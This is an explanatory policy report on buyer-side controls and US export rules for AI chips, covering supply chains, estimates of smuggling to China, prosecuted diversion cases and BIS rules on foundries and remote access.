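# Buyer-side due diligence and import controls in the trade in AI chips

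## What are buyer-side controls, and why consider them for AI chips?

Buyer-side controls are legal rules that bind the buyer of a good or the country that receives it. They can forbid a purchase, require a licence for it, or require the buyer to find out and disclose where the goods came from and who will use them. Governments apply such rules to narcotics, weapons, minerals and timber, but seldom to AI chips. For chips, they rely mainly on export controls, through which the supplying country forbids or licenses sales to certain places, persons or uses. The most important of these are set by the United States, whose firms design most of the world's advanced AI chips.

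An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Firms first made GPUs to draw images in video games, but they also suit AI because they do many simple calculations at once. The best known are the H100, the later H200 and the Blackwell series, all from the Californian company Nvidia. Developers rarely use these chips one at a time. A common server holds eight, and the data centres that train the largest models hold many thousands of servers.

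### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips, but other companies make them. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia names TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea as the foundries that make the chips. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory, and contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron do the assembly, testing and packaging, so the trade involves few companies up to this point.

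After that point, the chain branches. Some end customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy complete machines from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and others buy through distributors and resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, count only a few major distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. These distributors rarely deal with end customers and instead sell to resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world. The last link is the end user, the company or public body that operates the chips. The end user may also rent out computing time over a network to people who never own or import any chips.

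Even when the trade is lawful, the chip designer has only a partial view of where its chips go. In *Segment Information*, a note to the same accounts, Nvidia separates direct customers from the indirect customers who buy through them, and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be somewhere other than the customer's headquarters. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan brought in $42.3 billion of its $215.9 billion revenue that year. Nvidia is the company best placed to know where the end customers were, but it gives only an estimate, that 76% of the data-centre revenue from those Taiwan-based customers was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

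### Why export controls weaken after the first sale

Export controls work well at the first sale, when the seller is usually a large firm with a reputation to lose, still holds the goods, and may need a licence to ship them. After one or two resales, the exporter no longer sees the goods, which makes diversion easier. Diversion is the transfer of goods from an authorised buyer, place or use to an unauthorised one. A source told The Economist, in *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, that diverted goods often pass through several jurisdictions and front companies to hide their origin. The problem is significant for AI chips, since Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that computing power equal to that of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips was smuggled into China through 2025.

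An exporter's liability shrinks as it loses sight of its chips. Under US rules, Nvidia or a server builder is liable for what a reseller does later only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. Knowledge includes "awareness of a high probability" as well as certainty. The US agency in charge, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed replacing that phrase with "more likely than not" in *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004). The old phrase still applied in July 2025, when an exporter of chip-design software agreed to a $140 million resolution over sales to China. According to NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), that case marked an escalation because the agency relied on what the exporter had reason to know, not just on what it actually knew.

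The "Know Your Customer" guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes how far a seller must look into a sale. The seller must watch for red flags, meaning circumstances that suggest a wrong destination, user or use. For example, a small bakery might order several sophisticated lasers, or a customer might name a freight forwarder as the final destination. If a red flag appears, the seller must inquire, and if the answers do not explain it, the seller must drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS. The seller also may not keep itself ignorant, for instance by having its sales staff steer customers away from talking about end use. But if there are no red flags and no specific rule requires more, the seller has no duty to "go behind" what the customer has told it.

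BIS regulations don't, as a general rule, require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, although C4ADS, a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, writes in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) that they do. BIS does treat uncertainty about the final owner as a red flag, particularly for advanced computing goods, so an exporter should question a distributor's vague order. The distributor can still satisfy the exporter with a plausible answer.

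Foreign resellers later in the chain are still liable under US law, on the principle that "the law follows the goods", and BIS can fine them without another government's help. Arresting them is harder, because the US Department of Justice must first indict them and then extradite them. The evidence is also abroad, in company records and warehouses. Avellar and Grunewald think that tracing chips once a foreign company owns them may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. They would limit routine document checks mostly to direct sales by US companies and their subsidiaries, so the part of the chain where most resale happens would go largely without them.

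### The family of buyer-side measures

Somebody does own the chips at each of those later links, and that somebody is a buyer within reach of a government. The measures that a government could apply vary a good deal in severity, and all of them exist for other goods:

- A ban on acquiring makes the purchase itself unlawful. Since December 2022 the European Union has forbidden its companies to buy most Russian crude oil that travels by sea.
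- A duty to check lets the purchase go ahead but makes the buyer investigate it. Larger EU importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold must find out whether their suppliers' metal finances armed groups.
- An import licence puts an official between the buyer and the goods. A company that wants to bring in morphine needs its own government's authorisation for each consignment.
- An end-user certificate is a signed statement of who will use the goods, where and for what. A defence ministry that buys missiles typically signs one, with a promise not to pass them on without the supplier's consent.
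- An exclusion from public purchasing leaves private buyers alone and closes only the state's own purse. Under a law of 2018, US federal agencies may not buy telecommunications equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE.

These types are easy to combine. An importing state could grant licences only to buyers who have done their checks, and a supplying state could refuse to ship until it sees the importing state's paperwork. The buyer's duty can also come from a foreign government. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests that BIS use its export licences to make chip owners abroad prove periodically that their chips are not in China, as a condition of importing them. Buyers would have to provide the proof, and the supplying state would cut off further chips to those who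 did not.

Buyer-side controls are easily confused with the seller's duty to check its customer, partly because both are called due diligence. Suppose a reseller in Singapore buys 500 H100s from a distributor and sells them to a data-centre company in Malaysia. Under a seller's duty, the distributor asks the reseller about its plans, the reseller asks the data-centre company, and each may rely on the answer unless something looks wrong. Under a buyer's duty, the reseller would also have to establish where the chips came from and on what authority they left the United States. The data-centre company has no chip customer to check, since it sells no chips, but it would have to tell its own government who owns the company, where the chips are and what they are for.

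In practice, seller-side and buyer-side controls differ in what happens when a buyer lies. Under seller-side controls, if the seller asked its questions in good faith, a false answer mostly helps the seller, who can show that it asked. Under buyer-side controls, the buyer owes the answer to its own authorities, so a false answer is the buyer's offence in the country where it has its bank account and directors. Intermediaries would have both duties, because they both buy and sell.

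### Illicit transfers and unsafe ones

A transfer of the 500 chips could be illicit or unsafe. It is illicit if it breaks a law, as would happen under American law if the Malaysian company were a front and shipped the chips on to China without a licence. It is unsafe if it puts the chips with an operator who does not meet the security or safety conditions one thinks they require. An unsafe transfer may be lawful, since a genuine company that is entitled to its chips may still leave its servers open to thieves or rent them to anyone with a credit card.

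The distinction matters because governments have different stakes in the two problems. Whether a sale to China is illicit depends on US policy, which other governments may resent or ignore. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from a danger it considers common to all states, which is that terrorist groups and small pariah states could get enough computing power to build weapons or attack infrastructure. It compares AI chips with uranium and argues that governments should reliably know where high-end chips are and protect model weights, the files that hold a trained AI system, against theft. A receiving state with no interest in America's rivalry with China might accept obligations on buyers for such reasons.

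But the comparison with uranium can mislead. Nvidia sold $193.7 billion of data-centre products in a single year to ordinary commercial buyers, and no civilian trade in fissile material is comparable. Avellar and Grunewald add that some of the most worrying uses, including weapons development, may not need exceptionally large amounts of computing power. A regime that tracks every large cluster could therefore miss a small one used for such purposes. Buyer-side rules seem better suited to large operators, who have premises and auditors, than to a determined group with a few dozen chips.

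### Central inspection and the search for substitutes

Central inspection is a way to find out where chips are by having one body with a right of entry check sites in person. The body could be national, like BIS, or international, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. In the procedure Avellar and Grunewald describe for AI chips, inspectors would collect the licence, the inventory and a map of the racks in advance. They would then visit the data centre, read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and compare them with what the owner had reported.

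They rate this among the most effective methods available, though the ratings are their own judgement, not test results. Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators set out dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers for the inspection, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s partly because its early practice was to inspect declared facilities.

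States look for alternatives mainly because enforcement lacks money and staff, not because it is fallible, as every method is. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably cleared about $140 million in just three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce export controls. The Trump administration has since asked for $450 million for the whole agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would close the gap.

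Inspections also raise a problem of sovereignty. An American official has no right to enter a building in Kuala Lumpur unless Malaysia or the owner grants one, and governments dislike giving foreign agencies a standing right to search their companies. An international inspectorate would first need a treaty. Owners object too, because an inspector who walks the aisles and reads the inventory learns how much capacity a company has and how it is arranged, which would be useful to competitors. A duty on the buyer avoids some of these problems, because the company gathers the information itself and gives only what the rule requires to a government that already has authority over it.

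### Two conditions

The whole idea rests on the buyer being able to know, and on the buyer's state being willing to punish.

An end user knows everything about itself that a regulator would want to know: who owns it, where its machines are and what they run. (If it rents them out, it knows its tenants only about as well as a seller knows its customers.) A buyer has more trouble checking where its chips came from. Sellers can forge papers, and an honest company that buys a second-hand H100 has no central register in which to look up the serial number. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS create one. Front companies pose a different problem, because they know exactly what they are doing and will sign whatever form they get. A duty to disclose won't make them honest, but it can at most remove the excuse of ignorance and make the signed form evidence.

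Evidence is useful only where an authority will act on it. Lawyers told the Financial Times, in its July 2025 report *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, that receiving and selling restricted Nvidia chips is legal in China as long as the parties pay the tariffs. A Chinese company that buys smuggled chips on those terms has therefore broken no Chinese law by buying them. China's government can stop its companies from buying a chip, but it does not share the aims of the US export controls. Brookings' *Ball game's over* reports that the US licensed small sales of the H200 to China in February 2026, but Chinese companies had bought none by mid-May because Beijing objected.

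A diverted chip, though, usually has more than one buyer. A firm in a third country buys it before it reaches anyone in China, often lawfully and in a country whose government has reasons to stay on good terms with the United States. Singapore, for example, has arrested three people on suspicion of diverting AI servers worth $390 million. C4ADS (2026) finds that China has maintained its supply by exploiting gaps in coordination and enforcement between jurisdictions. Buyer-side duties are most likely to work in these third countries, where the government may be willing to act and the chips have not yet reached their final owner.

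## How do restricted AI chips reach forbidden buyers?

Restricted AI chips mostly reach China through companies in third countries, which often claim they will use the chips themselves. In every known case of diversion, the chips went through middlemen, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). This section starts with the size of the trade, because rules on buyers also burden honest companies and would be hard to justify if only a few thousand chips leaked.

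### How large the trade is

Epoch's central estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, and it is 90% confident that the number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. (A chip faster than the H100 counts as more than one.) The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

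Nobody counts smuggled chips at the border, so Epoch estimated the total in two ways. Its diversion estimate starts from chips that left legitimate supply chains, and its resale estimate starts from chips on sale in China. Every smuggled chip must go through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

Epoch based its diversion estimate on a database of allegations from indictments and press investigations of 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts it knew had failed. The cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounted this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived in China. Its central assumption is that the reports are 80% accurate, with further allowances for individual cases. It then scaled the result up roughly fourfold, assuming that about a quarter of diversion comes to light. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents,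 with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate depends heavily on that last multiplication. Epoch based the detection rate partly on evidence about tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), reasoning that when investigators catch a repeat offender they also learn about earlier deals. But it allows for rates from 10% to 80% in its main text, or 10% to 60% in its notes. Either range changes the estimate severalfold. Two cases, those of Super Micro and of a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, also account for nine-tenths of the database, and no court has established how many chips went to China in either. If big schemes are easier to spot than small ones, multiplying by four may exaggerate what investigators have missed.

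Epoch's resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 vendors, consistent with press investigations that found 70 to 100, and annual sales of about 200 to 12,000 chips per vendor. The upper limit on sales is higher for April to July 2025, when the United States was blocking sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million of hardware. Epoch then added chips that never reach the open market because the end user arranges the import, which it guesses make up about 18% of the total. This gives 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

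The evidence from sellers is the weak point here. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips, but its reporter spoke to only 11, and vendors have a reason to exaggerate their stock. A chip that one dealer sells to another could also be counted twice. Because Epoch multiplies one uncertain number by another, its range extends a long way upward.

Epoch blended the two estimates and gave more weight to the diversion estimate, because indictments contain specific quantities. The blended figure is still close to the higher estimate, since averaging lopsided distributions pulls the median up. The overlap between the estimates is only somewhat reassuring, because they aren't independent. Several cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the Super Micro servers that the Financial Times found on sale in China may be the ones in the American indictment.

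Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's estimate, made for CNAS in 2025, looks much lower, at about 140,000, but it covers only 2024 and counts chips, not H100-equivalents. They simulated shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and real cloud companies that act as fronts, buying in bulk from manufacturers and sending on part of what they buy. Their range runs from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand. Epoch's figure for 2024 is 169,000 chips, so the two estimates roughly agree for that year, though Epoch took much of its resale method from CNAS. Most of the difference comes from 2025, when Epoch thinks smugglers moved 280,000 chips. Those amount to 480,000 H100-equivalents, since about half were from the faster Blackwell series.

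### Resale through third countries

The largest alleged case is against three men tied to Super Micro. The indictment, made public in March 2026, does not name the company, but press reports do. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan, worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. The servers travelled from the United States through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repackage them and send them on to China. The third defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, was a broker and "fixer".

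Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers it ordered for the scheme ended up in China. Their most specific claim is that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods, while Epoch's model assumes between half and all of that amount.

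Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

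A buyer's duty could have bound Company-1, the purchaser. If the allegations are true, its executives ordered the servers knowing they were for China and helped forge the papers that showed Company-1 as the end user. Sources told Bloomberg that Company-1 is OBON, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was among the final customers, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Alibaba says it has no business ties with OBON and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. If the sources are right about OBON, Thailand was best placed to punish the purchase. The three people charged in this indictment all worked for or with the seller.

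A requirement to say where the servers would run might have caused difficulty for the people who allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers, even though they would have lied on a form too. In a passage of the indictment that Epoch quotes, prosecutors allege that Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" the quantities it was buying. An official who asked for the data centre's address and proof of its power supply could have noticed the lack of capacity, even without being able to tell a real server from a replica.

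Other governments have acted against intermediaries on their own territory. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The prosecutors say that 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Some of the defendants had set up the Japanese company that handled those eight, so this buyer knew whatever they knew. Japan could have punished the company for a false declaration, and Indonesia could have done the same to any buyer there that knew where the 50 servers were going. Taiwan's prosecutors are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for four of the nine, while conspiracy to break the export-control law in the United States carries up to 20 years.

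Singapore's prosecution relies on more general offences. *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the authorities added fraud and money-laundering charges against four people and brought charges against four companies. The case concerns servers that may have contained Nvidia chips subject to US export controls. A state may therefore be able to prosecute a buyer for lying without a special law on AI chips, although it must then prove fraud.

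Sometimes the first purchaser is in the United States. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors allege that two men used a fake property company in Tampa to ship 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The US could prosecute these buyers at home. Sellers' checks also catch some false buyers. Gerut describes three people who allegedly tried to order 750 servers for $170 million on behalf of invented Thai end users. One company's compliance checks stopped the purchase, and a second attempt also failed. Epoch leaves failed attempts like these out of its count.

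### Foreign subsidiaries and shell companies

A restricted company can also set up its own firm abroad to buy chips, instead of using an independent middleman. Epoch's resale estimate allows for this: about 18% of chips bypass China's vendors because end users obtain them themselves, typically through a shell company. Evidence is scarce because journalists find dealers through their advertisements, and a firm that buys only for its parent has no reason to advertise.

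The most important fact about the subsidiary buying the chips is who owns it. The subsidiary knows this, but the exporter has to work it out from the outside. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters use specialised software to search corporate filings for hidden links between their customers and restricted firms. They rate such checks as moderately effective, but only for screening before export, because the checks don't track customers afterwards. The country where the subsidiary is registered could require it to declare its ultimate owner when it buys the chips and again if the owner changes, and could punish false declarations. A nominee owner could still sign for someone else, but would be committing an offence in a country where the police can find them.

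### Data centres that later move their hardware

Some purchasers are real cloud companies with buildings and customers, which makes them much harder to recognise than shell companies. Megaspeed is the main suspected example. According to press reports that Epoch cites, it imported at least 136,000 GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000 GPUs. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or in transit. In Epoch's model, the number diverted ranges from zero to 50,000.

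Whatever happened, Megaspeed was in a position to know where its machines were. Malaysia has authority over the data centres and Singapore over the company, so either could have required Megaspeed to keep an inventory, report any removal and explain any shortfall, with a penalty for refusing. Megaspeed would then have had to account for the missing chips, whereas at present an outsider has to show that they went somewhere they shouldn't have.

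A check on delivery would not be enough, because servers can be moved after an inspection. A broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese electrical-appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the site and confirm that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch nevertheless lists the chips among those diverted. A duty on this kind of buyer would therefore have to last for as long as the chips are worth moving.

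### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese developer can get computing power without importing chips by renting them in a foreign data centre. US export rules generally permit this, subject to restrictions on end use and screening against sanctions lists. Epoch's estimate excludes rented capacity, so it doesn't measure how much American-designed hardware Chinese developers can use.

In a rental, the purchaser of the chips is the data centre's owner, who may have bought them lawfully and kept them where the papers said. The owner knows who pays the bill, but perhaps little else about the customer. Usually no state could punish the owner, because an ordinary rental breaks no export rule. A duty that covers only the location and ownership of the hardware would miss rentals, and strict checks on purchases might push more customers towards them. To cover rentals, a government would also have to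 make owners identify their customers.

### Why the final purchase is legal in China

The last buyer is usually in China. Lawyers told the Financial Times in 2025 that the trade is legal there if the parties pay the tariffs. There is little other support for that claim. OODA Loop, PC Gamer and Tom's Hardware repeat it, but they rely on the Financial Times. Epoch also treats selling the chips within China as legal, but cites no statute.

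The way people trade the chips is better evidence. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips, many with photographs. Public institutions also buy them. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* draws on procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026, in which Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. One contract was for four A100s, bought by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an institute under the industry ministry. Some of these chips may have entered China before the US restricted them (October 2022, for the A100), so the contracts do not prove smuggling. But a state institute would be unlikely to put the A100 in a procurement contract if buying one were a crime.

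The United States claims that its export controls bind foreigners who handle the goods, but a Chinese court has no reason to enforce American law. China's government also rejects the controls in principle. An embassy spokesperson told Gerut that China opposes "abusing export control measures".

The institute in Beijing therefore knew what it was buying, and China, the only state that could easily have punished it, had no law against the purchase. The lawyers' condition about tariffs could still matter, because Chinese sellers have described shipments that travel under false labels, and an importer who misdeclares servers to avoid the tariff would presumably be breaking Chinese customs law. Later in 2025 China restricted imports of the H20, which the United States had by then agreed to let companies sell there again, so whether a purchase is lawful may now depend on China's import policy for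 the particular chip.

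## What must buyers of AI hardware already do?

Buyers of AI chips who are outside the United States must not buy or use hardware that they know was supplied in breach of US export law. Since 19 November 2026, those who rent out computing power have also needed a US licence to provide large amounts of it to Chinese companies, and their suppliers must ask them who their customers are. BIS, the US export-control agency, imposes these duties, so a buyer in Malaysia or Germany owes them to a foreign government.

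### How US law binds a foreign purchaser

US export law binds foreign buyers because it stays with the goods through each resale. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS writes and enforces, cover American-made goods wherever they are. They also cover many foreign-made goods, which matters for AI chips because TSMC makes many of Nvidia's in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule brings these chips under US law if their makers used certain American software, technology or equipment. BIS kept the worldwide version of that rule for advanced chips when it revised its controls in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

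General Prohibition Ten of the EAR forbids anyone, including the buyer, to deal in goods covered by the regulations with knowledge that a violation involving them has occurred or is about to occur. Dealing includes buying, ordering, financing, storing, using, transporting and servicing. If a company in Jakarta buys a server that it knows a broker smuggled out of Taiwan, the company breaks US law when it pays for the server and again when it runs it, even if nobody involved is American. A bank that knowingly finances the purchase also breaks US law.

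General Prohibition Ten bans knowing purchases, which demands much less of buyers than due diligence would. Knowledge means the same for a buyer as for an exporter, so awareness of a high probability is enough. But the prohibition contains no general duty to investigate, so a buyer who sees no warning signs can take the goods without asking where they came from.

BIS can fine a foreign buyer, though it may struggle to collect the money. Its stronger penalty is to put the company on the Entity List, a list of foreign companies that nobody may supply with goods under the EAR without a licence. Being listed would hurt a cloud company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips much more than a shell company set up for a single order.

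### A warning against Huawei's chips

On 13 May 2025 BIS used General Prohibition Ten to discourage buyers everywhere from using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, which compete with Nvidia's. BIS named three models in its guidance, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It argued that advanced chips from Chinese designers probably depend on American design software, or on factory equipment built with American technology. If so, the companies involved needed a BIS licence to make them. A chip made without that licence is the product of a violation, and anyone who buys or uses it knowing this also commits an offence.

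BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, but soon replaced that sentence with a milder one about the risks of using them. The milder version fits the law better, because BIS would still have to show that somebody made the chips without a licence and that the buyer knew. The guidance makes the buyer's knowledge easier to prove, since a large company can hardly claim to be unaware of the guidance.

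The guidance also comes close to imposing a duty to check. BIS told buyers to confirm with the supplier, before taking the chips, that the necessary US authorisations exist. Huawei is unlikely to have them, so in practice the check works as a ban. BIS made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to analyse what it can do.

A warning like this can work without inspectors, but its effect depends on how much the buyer needs American suppliers. A European cloud company that runs mostly on Nvidia hardware has good reason to avoid Ascend chips. A Chinese company that can't get Nvidia's best chips anyway has little reason to. China's commerce ministry also warned in May 2025 that anyone who carries out the American measure, or helps to, may be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. A multinational with business in both countries could therefore get into trouble whether it buys the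 chips or refuses them.

### Buyers with parents in restricted countries

US export controls on American-designed chips depend on a buyer's ownership as well as its location. Since October 2023 BIS has required a licence to supply advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). A law firm's summary, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), lists 24 members of that group, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese group therefore can't lawfully avoid the control by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

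In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on how this requirement applies to companies with such parents. Companies that already held chips had reason to worry, because General Prohibition Ten covers use as well as purchase. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, BIS assured genuine data-centre operators whose activities otherwise comply with the EAR that they do not have to stop using, storing or servicing their chips because of the guidance. The assurance holds only "until further notice", so it gives operators little basis for planning a data centre that will run for many years.

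### When the seller checks the buyer

When a chip designer buys manufacturing from a foundry, by contrast, BIS put most of the checking on the foundry, as the seller. It did so after a case in which a buyer may have fronted for another company. In October 2024 Reuters reported that a chip TSMC had made for a Chinese designer, Sophgo, matched one inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, although US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei with such chips. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

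In January 2025 BIS published what lawyers call the foundry rule, officially BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It rests on a rebuttable presumption. When a foundry makes an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that it is a controlled AI chip for data centres unless there is a recognised ground for treating it otherwise. One ground is that the designer is "approved", meaning that BIS has accepted it by name, or "authorised", a status that depends mainly on where the designer and its parent are based. Another is evidence about the finished chip, chiefly that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. (An H100 has 80 billion.)

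Before the presumption, a foundry that knew little about its customer could make the chip and plead ignorance. Under the presumption, the foundry can't deliver the chip until it gets answers, which gives an honest designer a reason to provide them. It helps that very few foundries can make such chips and that all of them are large companies under constant scrutiny. There are far more resellers and cloud companies, and many are new.

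In November 2026, BIS tightened the rule by removing some of the grounds for rebutting the presumption when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in one of a long list of countries. Foundries and packaging companies now also need a licence to transfer controlled AI chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. This can hurt buyers who have done nothing wrong. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that only designers from Taiwan and two groups of US partner countries can be authorised. Israel is in neither group, so Israeli designers without approved status face immediate disruption.

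### Duties written into an export licence

BIS can also require a buyer to accept obligations as a condition of a licence, even when the buyer is in China. In January 2026 it announced, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), that it would consider applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau case by case. The chips must have a total processing performance (TPP), the American regulatory measure of computing power, below 21,000. Their memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X is just under the TPP limit, at 20,919.

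Three of the conditions of such a licence apply to different parties. The exporter may not send China more than half as many units of a chip as it sells for use in the United States. An independent laboratory must test the chips. The Chinese recipient must check its own customers so that it doesn't pass the computing power on to anyone who could not have got the licence.

The customer checks are truly a buyer's duty, since nobody else could perform them. But China's government has no reason to enforce a promise made to BIS, and American officials can't easily visit the data centre to see whether the recipient is keeping it. BIS can refuse the next licence, but that only threatens companies that want more chips. Chinese companies had also bought no H200s under the new policy by mid-May 2026, so the conditions went largely untested in their first months.

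### The rule on remote access

Until late 2026, most companies assumed that a data centre outside China could rent computing power to Chinese customers without breaking US export rules. BIS set out to end this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that it released on 16 November and that took effect on 19 November. Companies must already comply with an interim final rule while BIS collects public comments, which it is doing for this one until 19 January 2027. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order.

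Under the central provision, a supplier needs a licence for hardware going to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in restricted countries. BIS will judge applications case by case, and none of the usual licence exceptions applies.

BIS also looks beyond the data centre's direct customers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a supplier may need a licence if a permitted customer uses the computing power to train models for a Chinese company, or only provides models to one. A European developer that rents a large cluster in Norway and sells its model to a firm in Shanghai could therefore create a problem for the Norwegian data centre. The law firm expects data centres to rewrite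 their contracts to let them find out what their customers are doing.

The supplier's duty to ask is stricter than before. BIS's older guidance let a seller accept what the customer said if no red flag appeared. Under the new rule, BIS expects the supplier to get information about how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, that is a red flag, and BIS presumes the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The supplier can then resolve the red flag before shipping, apply for a licence or drop the sale.

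This is formally a duty on the seller, but it comes close to a duty on the buyer to disclose. No provision orders a data centre to give its customer information to a supplier, though it can't expect to receive chips if it refuses. The same presumption that BIS used to make foundries question chip designers now gives chip sellers a reason to question data centres.

If a data centre later starts to provide computing power above the threshold to restricted companies, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the hardware, even if the chips don't move. The owner or operator of the hardware then needs a licence, whether or not it took part in the original sale. A supplier who ships without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement in writing, so that the recipient can't claim it didn't know. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds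 that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's customer checks.

### What 12 million TPP means in chips

A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Nvidia's specifications, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre passes the threshold when it gives restricted companies access to 758 H100s, or 95 of the common eight-chip servers.

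National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) makes approximate calculations for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

These are small installations by industry standards. The order of 2,400 H100s that a broker arranged for a Chinese appliance company was three times as large. At the same price per chip, 758 chips would cost about $38 million. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now formally rescinded, would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Unless BIS raises the threshold, it will cover smaller installations as chips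 get faster.

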